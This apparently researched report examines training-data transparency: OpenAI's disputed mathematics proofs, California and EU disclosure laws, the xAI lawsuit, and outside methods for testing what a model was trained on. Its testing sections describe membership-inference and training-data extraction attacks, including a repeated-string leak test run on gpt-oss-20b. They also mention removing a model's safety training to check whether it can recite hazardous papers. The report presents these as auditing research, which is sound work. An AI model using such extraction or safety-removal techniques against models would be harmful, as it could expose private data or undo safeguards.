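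OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it became public, and said that they had used no specific user data to solve the problem. But the pair had used Codex, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It also pointed out that its Euler proof, unlike theirs, involves no outside force. This difference is reasonable evidence that the model did not copy their Euler proof. It is weaker evidence about Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's proof does rely on a force, although the company says it set groups of agents to work on every version of the problem. Dated prompts and records of what went into the training data would be much better evidence.

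This uncertainty affects what mathematicians are willing to share. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that if a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort, researchers have reason to stop discussing promising ideas in public. They may also hesitate to use a company's tools for unpublished work.

Outsiders can only partly check the cost of the results. OpenAI reported that the Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion output tokens but did not give a price. Outside estimates range from over $10 million to about $15 million. The lower figure implies an average of about $77 per million output tokens, but outsiders don't know what the model costs to run. For October, OpenAI reported an average of about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking" per result, a unit that only the company can convert into processor time. If that average leaves out failed attempts, it also understates the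 time needed for a discovery. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be about 32 hours per published family.

The hardest thing for outsiders to check is whether a solution was already in the training data. A complete published solution to a Millennium problem would almost certainly have been noticed, so for those problems the doubt is mainly about unpublished work and uncredited ideas. A little-known problem may have been solved in a forgotten paper, as some Erdős problems were. Such a paper would show that the result is not new, but outsiders who find none still can't conclude that the model worked out the answer itself, because the training data are private.

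### What mathematicians want developers to disclose

Elchanan Mossel had proposed a strict remedy before the autumn releases, in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026). He argues that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, so if a developer attributes a discovery to a model's reasoning, others must be able to find out whether the model merely retrieved someone's work. He would require the developer to publish the exact training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's design and weights, and a complete transcript of the prompts and answers that led to the discovery.

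The training data would let others search for an earlier solution, the transcript would show how much the human users contributed, and the weights would let others repeat the experiment on the same model. Access to the same model matters because developers keep changing their models. OpenAI, for instance, switched to a further-trained version partway through the Navier–Stokes effort. Mossel considers the data most important but concedes that a search could miss a solution written in another language or in different terms.

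Commercial developers would find his standard hard to meet, and one with a genuine safety reason for keeping its weights private could not meet it. The standard also depends on a sharp contrast between reasoning and plagiarism. Most mathematics lies somewhere between the two, including the Yang–Mills proof, which builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Finding Balaban's papers in the training data would show whom to credit, but not that the model had copied the proof.

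A day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Woit (2026) suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians adopt the standards of experimental science. He proposed that anyone who uses AI agents to get a result should explain which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. He accepted that mathematicians can check a proof without repeating the work that produced it, but gave three other reasons for disclosure: others could learn the method, dates and prompts would help to settle priority, and journals might treat a result differently if someone obtained it by typing "solve problem X".

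The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has had the most direct influence on OpenAI. The company approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they formed an independent group of nine instead. Its members are unpaid. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing restricting what they say in public except confidentiality requirements.

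The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians before issuing *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It recommended that companies that continue publish how they chose the problems, how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve, and the details in the table below. It also asked them to cite earlier work, deposit the papers in repositories that no AI company controls, and pay for the work of understanding the papers.

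| Item | Who asks for it | Navier–Stokes proof (September) | 722 manuscripts (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mossel, Woit | withheld | withheld |
| Training code and weights | Mossel | withheld | withheld |
| Name of the model | AGMAI | "internal model" | not given |
| Prompts | all three | described in outline | not published in full |
| Record of the model's reasoning | Mossel (complete), AGMAI (summary) | a short account of the search | ten summaries |
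| Time and cost | AGMAI | hours and tokens, no price | average computing per result |
| Formal proof | AGMAI | yes | about 42 per cent of main results |

OpenAI disclosed more in October than in September and said it had drawn on the group's advice. It published the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and said it was looking into alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. It also promised better citations and explanations in future releases. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reported that the prompts were missing, although thezvi quotes a line telling the model to solve each problem even if it was "open".

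The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's first request by using a private model. That request matters for checking as well as for fairness, because other researchers with access to the model could run the same prompts and see how often they succeed. But the advisory group did not ask for training data or code, so a company could follow all the group's advice on disclosure and still leave outsiders unable to search the data for an earlier solution.

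### The reasons given for withholding

OpenAI said in its Navier–Stokes announcement that the model was still being trained and that the company was concentrating on understanding it, which would help it decide how fast to pursue further advances. It did not say that it was keeping the model private because release would be dangerous. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it called the "responsible development and deployment" of such abilities important beyond mathematics. These remarks suggest caution, but OpenAI named no particular harm in them, unlike when it withheld GPT-2.

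Both companies have given safety reasons for delaying models in general. Business Today, summarising reporting by Axios, says an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow future releases, and that Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. It also describes the Claude model behind the Riemann proof as an unreleased research version. Neither company's statement explains why it would withhold the prompts for a mathematics problem. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its Navier–Stokes prompts, so it evidently considered them safe to show to at least some outsiders.

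The reasons for holding back written proofs concerned quality. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reported that Alpöge published only Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable "slop", and that his attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI had a written proof for Yang–Mills by 9 September but postponed its release until the formal version was complete, according to a company statement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The committee then wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before distributing it.

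OpenAI had already announced its claim, so checking the argument before releasing it left the public with only the claim for weeks. Checking first is a sensible rule for claims nobody has heard of, but in this case AGMAI called for immediate release. Within hours of the committee publishing the Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into written explanations. Woit recounts in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that when the committee released OpenAI's text, it defended the delay as part of its duty to check the work. The release also included OpenAI's more ambitious physics claims, among them a supposed "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of the known particles. The committee's assessments of that material were still highly incomplete, and Woit objected that the construction lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

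## Written summaries of training data and the laws that require them

The mathematicians who advise OpenAI can only ask it to disclose more about its models, but California and the European Union now require many AI developers to publish written summaries of their training data. A summary is the least revealing form of disclosure because readers see the developer's description instead of the data.

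### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of description and three kinds of access to the data.

| Level | What the reader receives | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset description | the developer's account of the data's sources, size, content and cleaning | whether the account covers the required topics, but hardly anything about its truth |
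| 1b. Supply-chain description | an account of who collected, licensed, sold and labelled the data | the same, though suppliers and workers may recognise a false statement |
| 2a. Membership queries | a yes or no answer on whether a given document is in the data | documents the reader already has, if the answers are honest |
| 2b. Partial access | a sample, or some of the datasets | the content of that part |
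| 2c. Full access | all the data for one or more stages of training | what those data contain, if the developer has left nothing out |

Outsiders can rarely check a description against the finished model. A model can learn from a document without repeating it, so failing to extract a text does not show that it was absent from the training data. Questioning a model also cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what a company paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues think regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who know that a statement is false.

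Membership queries would suit a dataset that a developer withholds as hazardous, because the person asking already has the document and learns only whether the developer used it. An auditor could submit several hundred dangerous virology papers and count the positive answers. But the answers come from the developer, and the auditor could not confirm them without access to the data. A search for exact wording would also miss a paraphrase or translation that could teach a model much the same thing. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer such queries. Answering them would be costly and might reveal how developers train their models.

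With partial access, an auditor can estimate how much a filter missed. If the auditor reads 3,000 documents chosen at random from the filtered data and finds nothing hazardous, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one document in 1,000 is hazardous. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain almost a million hazardous ones. The auditor also has to trust that the developer chose the sample at random.

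Even full access doesn't prove that the disclosed data are exactly the data the developer trained on. Outsiders can partly test whether the developer used the disclosed data by comparing how well the model predicts that text and similar text from elsewhere. Undisclosed training data are much harder to detect, because the tester has to know what to look for. A developer could therefore support a false filtering claim by handing over a clean dataset and leaving out a hazardous one.

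### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law, which covers any person, company or government agency that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces content such as text, images, video or audio) for the public. The developer must post documentation on its website before making the system available to Californians, even if the system is free. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022, and it applies again whenever an update, including fine-tuning, materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The law has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

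The documentation must include a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and type of data points, when the data were collected and first used, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range. Under the law, training includes testing and fine-tuning, so a developer cannot limit the summary to pre-training data.

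The ninth topic, which matters most for a filtering claim, requires a developer to state whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. The developer doesn't have to name the subjects it removed, describe the filter, or report how much data the filter removed. A sentence about cleaning the data "to improve quality and safety" might well satisfy this requirement.

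AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. These exemptions depend on a system's purpose, not its data, so a public chatbot trained on dangerous virology would not qualify. Its developer would seldom need an exemption, because a summary such as "articles from scientific journals" reveals nothing dangerous. The law doesn't cover models that the public cannot use, such as the one that produced OpenAI's mathematical proofs.

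An earlier version of the bill would have required more. According to Shen and colleagues, companies and their lobbyists objected that its definitions were vague, that its requirements might not be feasible, and that it did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with the high-level summary, allowed ranges in place of exact figures, and narrowed the bill to generative AI.

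### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires each provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the European Commission. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one.

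The Commission published its template in July 2025. It covers every stage of training and divides the data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material collected from the web, user data and synthetic data, which a program generates. Providers must name the large public datasets. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content, though the rule is lighter for small companies. A fixed format makes summaries easier to compare, whereas California lets each developer choose its own.

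In a separate part of the template, on data processing, providers describe in general terms how they respected copyright owners' requests to have their work left out, and how they avoided or removed content that is illegal in the EU. A provider apparently need not mention a filter for hazardous biology, because that material mostly comes from legal scientific publications. The Act does require more detail about data selection and filtering in non-public technical documents that the provider keeps for the EU's AI Office. The office can also seek access to a model.

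### What published summaries tell a safety auditor

OpenAI met the California requirement with a short document that lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that it tries to reduce the personal information in its datasets and that users can opt out of training. According to Popular AI, the document groups the data across OpenAI's systems and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

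Google published one brief statement covering generative AI services from Search and YouTube to Gemini. In it, Google is more direct than OpenAI about some legally awkward facts, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. Anthropic tried to address every required topic and gave some information on how it acquired and processed its data. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright.

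A safety auditor would have trouble using OpenAI's or Google's summary, because each one covers many models, while a filtering claim is about a single model. Even a developer who wrote a separate summary for every model could comply with both laws and still leave most of the auditor's questions unanswered.

| Auditor's question | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer filter the data, and why? | must state whether it cleaned or modified them, and the purpose | must describe measures on illegal content and copyright |
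| Which subjects did the filter target, and by what rule? | not required | not required for legal material |
| How much did it remove? | not required | not required |
| How often did it make mistakes? | not required | not required |
| What data did fine-tuning add? | general description | general description |

These are largely the details that O'Brien and colleagues found missing from developers' public statements in 2025, before California's duty took effect.

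### Safety as a ground for redaction

A different California law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), has a more developed rule on secrecy. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). SB 53 requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new model. The largest of these developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

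Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

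If such a rule applied to datasets, it would improve on the explanation in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which cited both competition and safety without connecting either to a particular item. But SB 53 governs safety documents and doesn't require a developer to publish a dataset, justify withholding one, or keep a copy.

SB 53 could still apply to a filtering claim. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it told the public that it had removed dangerous virology from its data to prevent a catastrophe, but knew that the data still contained it. The state would need evidence from inside the company to prove the violation.

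### Three gaps in a filtering claim

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between the aims of disclosure laws and their results. Their analysis mainly concerns privacy, copyright and data quality, but it also applies to a developer's statement such as "We filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data."

The "specification gap" is a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge how much confidence to place in an AI system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. Supporters have since given the law a larger role. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without data transparency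 nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it.

That is a good argument for much more disclosure than AB 2013 requires. Publishing everything an auditor would want to know about a filter could be unwise, since a list of the removed documents would show an attacker what to look for. Publishing error rates and total counts carries much less risk, and California could require them without asking for the documents.

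The enforcement gap concerns both whether developers publish a summary and whether the summary is true. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. The state attorney general will probably enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect the penalties. Shen and colleagues see no clear path to enforcement, although Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. The EU is better equipped, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

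Larger fines encourage companies to publish summaries but do not make false ones easier to detect. Detecting false claims can be hard even when a regulator can buy the product and test it, as with food labels in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that labels on 48 per cent of sampled products misstated vitamin A and C content, but it later gave up random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. An agency checking a filtering claim has a harder task, because few of its staff will be AI experts and examining the model alone is not enough to establish whether the claim is true.

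Developers may also have reasons to say as little as possible. A company that admits its data contain copyrighted books risks a lawsuit that could cost far more than the penalty for a vague summary. A company might also say little about hazardous data if it feared liability for what its model helped someone do. A specific written statement is still useful because it records what the developer claimed on a particular date. If a former employee or a court later produces contrary evidence, the developer cannot easily say that it meant something else. A statement as general as OpenAI's is much harder to contradict with later evidence.

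Even an accurate and well-enforced summary may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. For a summary to have an effect, consumers have to understand it, have a better product to switch to, and put enough pressure on companies to change their behaviour. Market pressure is unlikely to reward careful filtering, because the benefit goes to the public at large. Someone choosing a chatbot for office work gains nothing personally from the removal of virology from its training data. Journalists, researchers and regulators are more promising readers, and Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind.

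A disclosure rule can also change what companies report without improving what they do. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. Similarly, a developer could describe routine removal of spam and duplicates as "safety filtering" and still satisfy AB 2013 without removing any dangerous biology data.

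### Trade secrets, cost and the case against AB 2013

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops Grok and is now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI contends that a model's performance depends heavily on the quality and uniqueness of its data, so developers invest heavily in finding good sources. A rival who learned those sources could avoid some of that expense. In a later brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its data could give competitors useful information.

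xAI's request for an injunction, a court order to suspend enforcement during the case, predicted that the law would "gut the AI industry", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. This is hard to reconcile with the summaries that companies have published, including one from xAI itself that names broad groups such as public internet data. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that Grok was trained on the internet.

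The trade-secret argument is much stronger against publishing a full list of sources or the exact rules of a filter. Fuller disclosure is also more burdensome. A short document is easy to write, but making trillions of words searchable for membership queries would take considerable computing power. California's law requires little detail, so it mostly avoids both objections but gives a safety auditor little information.

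Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out xAI's three constitutional arguments against California's training-data law. The company claims that the law compels it to speak, takes its property by making it disclose trade secrets, and is too vague. This is the main court challenge to a training-data law, and xAI's reason for secrecy is commercial. None of the three arguments is that describing the data would endanger the public.

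Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). California also argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A developer that resisted disclosure on safety grounds would probably have to give specifics too, perhaps to the court in confidence.

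xAI appealed, and much now depends on how strictly the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviews the law. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must advance a substantial state interest without going further than necessary. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure laws would survive. California wants a more lenient test, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief that argues for relaxed review when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

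Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws. One judge, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so a ruling for California would not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

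Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) describes the same court's decision on California's climate-disclosure rules, issued nine days before the hearing. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that requiring them to report emissions across the supply chain and to assess climate-related financial risk probably violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. By analogy, requiring a factual summary of a developer's own datasets looks fairly safe. A duty to report on outside data suppliers and SB 53's requirement that developers publish their approach to catastrophic risk might be more vulnerable.

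## Testing training-data claims from outside

An outsider who doubts a developer's description of its training data may be able to test the model itself. An interface lets them question the model and examine its answers. Having the weights also lets them compute the probability the model gives to any text, inspect its internal values and train it further. These methods can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data. They are much worse at showing that a text was absent, which is what an outsider needs to confirm when a developer says it filtered out hazardous biology.

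### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. A model therefore tends to predict that text slightly better than similar text that is new to it. The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. The tester runs the suspected text through the model and records how much probability the model gave to each actual next token. The average result, called the loss, is low when the model predicts the text well.
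2. The tester does the same for comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data.
3. If the suspected text has an unusually low loss for a text of its kind, the tester flags it as probably used.

The second step is necessary because some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. A standard software licence, for example, will have a low loss in almost any model. Some testers correct for this by checking how much a compression program can shrink the text, or by comparing the text's loss with the loss on slightly altered versions.

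Many interfaces return only text, without probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only text, based on how many short word sequences from the suspected text appear in the model's output. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's internals. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) describes a test that uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change for the model to fit an item better, and looks at how the model's internal features shift in response.

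The strongest tests use reference models, which the tester trains for the comparison. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained each reference model on a random half of a large pool of web text, so about half of the models had trained on any given document. They then checked whether the examined model's loss on that document was closer to the losses of the reference models that had trained on it or of those that had not.

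### How accurate the tests are

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the chance that the test ranks a random item used in training above a random item that wasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. On models trained with a single pass over a typical amount of data, as is common in large training runs, the test scored between 0.547 and 0.699.

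Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with model size. A model with 85 million parameters scored best, and one with 489 million scored worst. Adding reference models soon brought little improvement, and going from 128 to 256 raised the score by only 0.2 per cent. Repetition in the training data had a larger effect. When a model with 44 million parameters was trained for two passes over half as much text, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

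An outsider testing a secret dataset would probably do worse than Hayes and colleagues, who knew the design and training setup of the model they were testing and drew their reference models' data from the same pool. A developer that withholds its data and code also withholds what a tester needs to build good reference models. Few outsiders could afford to train even one reference model of commercial size. However, the largest model in the study was tiny by commercial standards, so the study's results may not apply exactly to commercial models.

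Some earlier studies reported much better scores, around 0.8, but many of their tests may have been detecting a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. The researchers had treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as used in training and later texts as unused. Older and newer texts mention different events and differ in style, so a test can score well just by telling them apart. Hayes and colleagues report that current tests often barely beat guessing when both groups come from the same source and period.

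A tester checking a biology filter would face the same difficulty. The comparison requires virology papers that resemble the suspected ones in every relevant way but were certainly not in the training data. Papers published after the model's cutoff certainly weren't in the data, but they may discuss new outbreaks and use new terms. Without a proper comparison group, the tester doesn't know how often the test wrongly identifies a paper as training data.

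The tester can avoid this problem by planting a marker in advance. For instance, a website owner could generate 1,000 random strings of the same form and publish only one. If a later model assigns a higher probability to the published string than to all 999 others, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 1,000. But this works only for pages that someone marked before the developer collected them, and nobody should publish dangerous biology just to test whether a model was trained on it.

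### What a flagged document means

Even a test with known error rates can mislead if few of the candidate documents were used in training. Suppose a tester has 10,000 candidate documents and the developer trained on 1 per cent of them. If the test flags 5 per cent of the used documents and 1 per cent of the unused ones, it will flag about 5 used documents and 99 unused ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags will be wrong.

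| | Used in training | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 99 | 104 |
| Not flagged | 95 | 9,801 | 9,896 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only five of the 104 flagged documents were in the training data, so the probability that a flagged document was used is about 4.8 per cent. If the developer had used half of the candidates, the same test would have flagged 250 used documents and 50 unused ones, and the probability would be 83 per cent. The tester therefore needs a good estimate of how many candidates the developer used to interpret a flag, but that number is often what is in dispute.

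The tester learns even less when the test does not flag a document. The chance that the document was in the training data falls from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent.

Testing documents in groups can help. If a developer used all of 1,000 suspected papers, the test would flag about 50 of them, compared with about 10 in a comparable group of unused papers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But if the developer had filtered the papers and missed 1 per cent of them, the test would flag 10.4 on average, which no tester could distinguish from 10. A group test can therefore show that a developer did not filter a set of papers at all, but not that the filter missed a few.

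### Recovering memorised text

Language models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them word for word. A tester can give a model the opening of a document and check whether it continues with the original text. If it reproduces several distinctive paragraphs exactly, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The tester doesn't need reference models or an estimate of how many documents the developer used.

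If a model reproduces a passage from a document, the tester has to rule out a few other explanations before concluding that the model was trained on that document. The model might have found the text with a search tool, which the tester can exclude by running downloaded weights on a computer without an internet connection. The passage might also be a stock phrase. Or the model might have learned it from another page that quoted the document, in which case the passage was in the training data but the document itself may not have been.

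A tester with no particular document in mind can have the model generate a lot of text and search it for passages that exist elsewhere. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines how well membership inference helps with this kind of search. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily membership inference detected an item and how easily they could extract it.

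Automated tools can also look for leaks of training data. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a test of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The tool had the model repeat a string many times, which can make some models stop repeating and produce training text instead. The model passed the test in 254 of 256 attempts. The technique therefore seldom worked on this model, but the result reveals almost nothing about what its training data contained.

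### Why exclusion is harder to show than inclusion

Recovering a document from a model can refute a developer's claim to have excluded it from the training data. Failing to recover it, however many times a tester tries, cannot prove the claim, because the model may have learned from the document without memorising it or the tester may have used the wrong prompts.

Failed attempts to make a model recite a text can still provide some evidence about its training data if the tester chooses the texts well. Suppose a model readily recites well-known papers on general biology but none of the equally well-known papers on dangerous viruses. The developer may have filtered the virus papers out of the training data, or safety training may stop the model from reciting them. Someone with the weights could try to remove that safety training and repeat the test.

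Recovering a document may also not refute a developer's claim, because developers usually say that they filtered the data, not that they removed everything. In a trial by O'Brien and colleagues, a keyword filter caught about 98 per cent of the biology papers it was meant to catch, which would leave about 200 of every 10,000 in the training data. An outsider could recover one of those papers even if the developer had truthfully said that it filtered the data. Unless the developer says how much the filter missed, it is hard to find any result that would contradict the claim.

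### The filtering claim for gpt-oss

OpenAI made a claim of this kind in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pre-training data as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI says it filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters it had made for GPT-4o to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

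OpenAI does not say in the model card which subjects the filters covered, how many documents they removed or what their error rates were. The claim also applies only to pre-training. For post-training, OpenAI mentions problems from coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, but does not mention a filter.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in the *Deep Ignorance* study, wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that he was glad OpenAI had acknowledged filtering as a safety measure. But he pointed out that the company had not indicated how much effort it put in, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filter was, so nobody could draw strong conclusions about whether it worked. He found the lack of detail understandable, but thought a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets. Although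 he studied the subject, he had not known that OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4o.

### Clues in the token representations

Outsiders soon found that they could learn something about gpt-oss's training data from its weights. The model works with a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token, the weights include an embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers that represents the token inside the model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, began by measuring the overall size of each embedding. Tokens that rarely or never appeared in training should generally have small embeddings.

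Some of the largest embeddings belonged to English words that are very common or typical of reasoning about code. The author suggested that OpenAI might have trained the model on coding last. Many of the largest non-English embeddings belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. These phrases must have been common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. But OpenAI may have trained the model on different text, so their presence in the vocabulary does not show whether they were in the training data.

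To find out, the author gave the models about 50 of these Chinese tokens and asked four times for each token's translation and language. A model receives each token as a single number that carries no information about its characters, so it can translate the token reliably only if training has connected that number with a meaning. The larger gpt-oss model answered correctly all four times for ten of the tokens, including one that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", and incorrectly every time for about half of them. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly, so the phrases are not especially hard to translate.

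The same test worked on GPT-5, whose weights are private, because GPT-5 shares most of its vocabulary with gpt-oss. The author concluded that both models were trained on phrases from adult websites.

When a model recognises a phrase, that is fairly good evidence that the phrase was in its training data, but it does not show where the phrase came from. The models tended to recognise phrases that have more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of those results are spam and others are lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned an obscene phrase from one of these lists. Failure to recognise a phrase is weaker evidence that it was absent, because a model might not learn a phrase that occurs only a few times.

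A reader objected that many things affect the size of an embedding and that the analysis needed controlled experiments. The reader also asked whether gpt-oss uses one table of embeddings for both input and output, which would complicate the interpretation. It probably uses two, since two separate tables would contain about 1.16 billion numbers, the total OpenAI gives in the model card. The translation test is less vulnerable to these objections because the author used embedding size only to choose which tokens to try.

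The method can't check OpenAI's claim about biology because it works on rare phrases that have their own token. The tokens in a virology paper also occur in much harmless text.

### What scores on biology tests can show

A more direct approach is to test the model on dangerous biology. A low score could result from filtered training data, later suppression of what the model had learned, refusal to answer, or a general weakness in science. A tester can narrow down the cause by training the model to stop refusing and by testing it on related subjects. If the model does well on general biology and badly only on dangerous viruses, a general weakness in science can't explain the low score.

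A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge would count against the filter, but not conclusively. The model might have learned the answers from harmless sources, or the test might be too easy to guess. WMDP-Bio, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. Three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they could see only the options, without the question.

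*Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* reported no substantial weakness on any biology task, even on a virology test where a good filter should have made a difference. Its author guessed that the filter did very little, but put the chance that it had a large effect at about 40 per cent. One commenter replied that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on standard tests and that it was much less capable than it looked. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that written tests cover only some of the skills needed to handle real viruses.

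To measure how filtering the training data affected gpt-oss, a tester would need a second version that OpenAI had trained in the same way on unfiltered data, and OpenAI has not published one. Comparing gpt-oss with other models, such as o4-mini, cannot isolate the filter's effect, because those models differ from gpt-oss in many other ways.

### Comparing filtered and unfiltered models

O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison with their own models in *Deep Ignorance*. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the models differed only in their training data. The filter used a list of 6,178 terms, and the "strong" version removed every document that contained at least two of them. The "weak" version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the documents flagged by the list and restored some of them.

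The team removed the 405 easily guessed questions from the multiple-choice test. In a second test, the team checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options together. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on all three tests in the table.

| Filter | Pre-training documents removed | Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | Hazard-related biology, options not shown | General knowledge |
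|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

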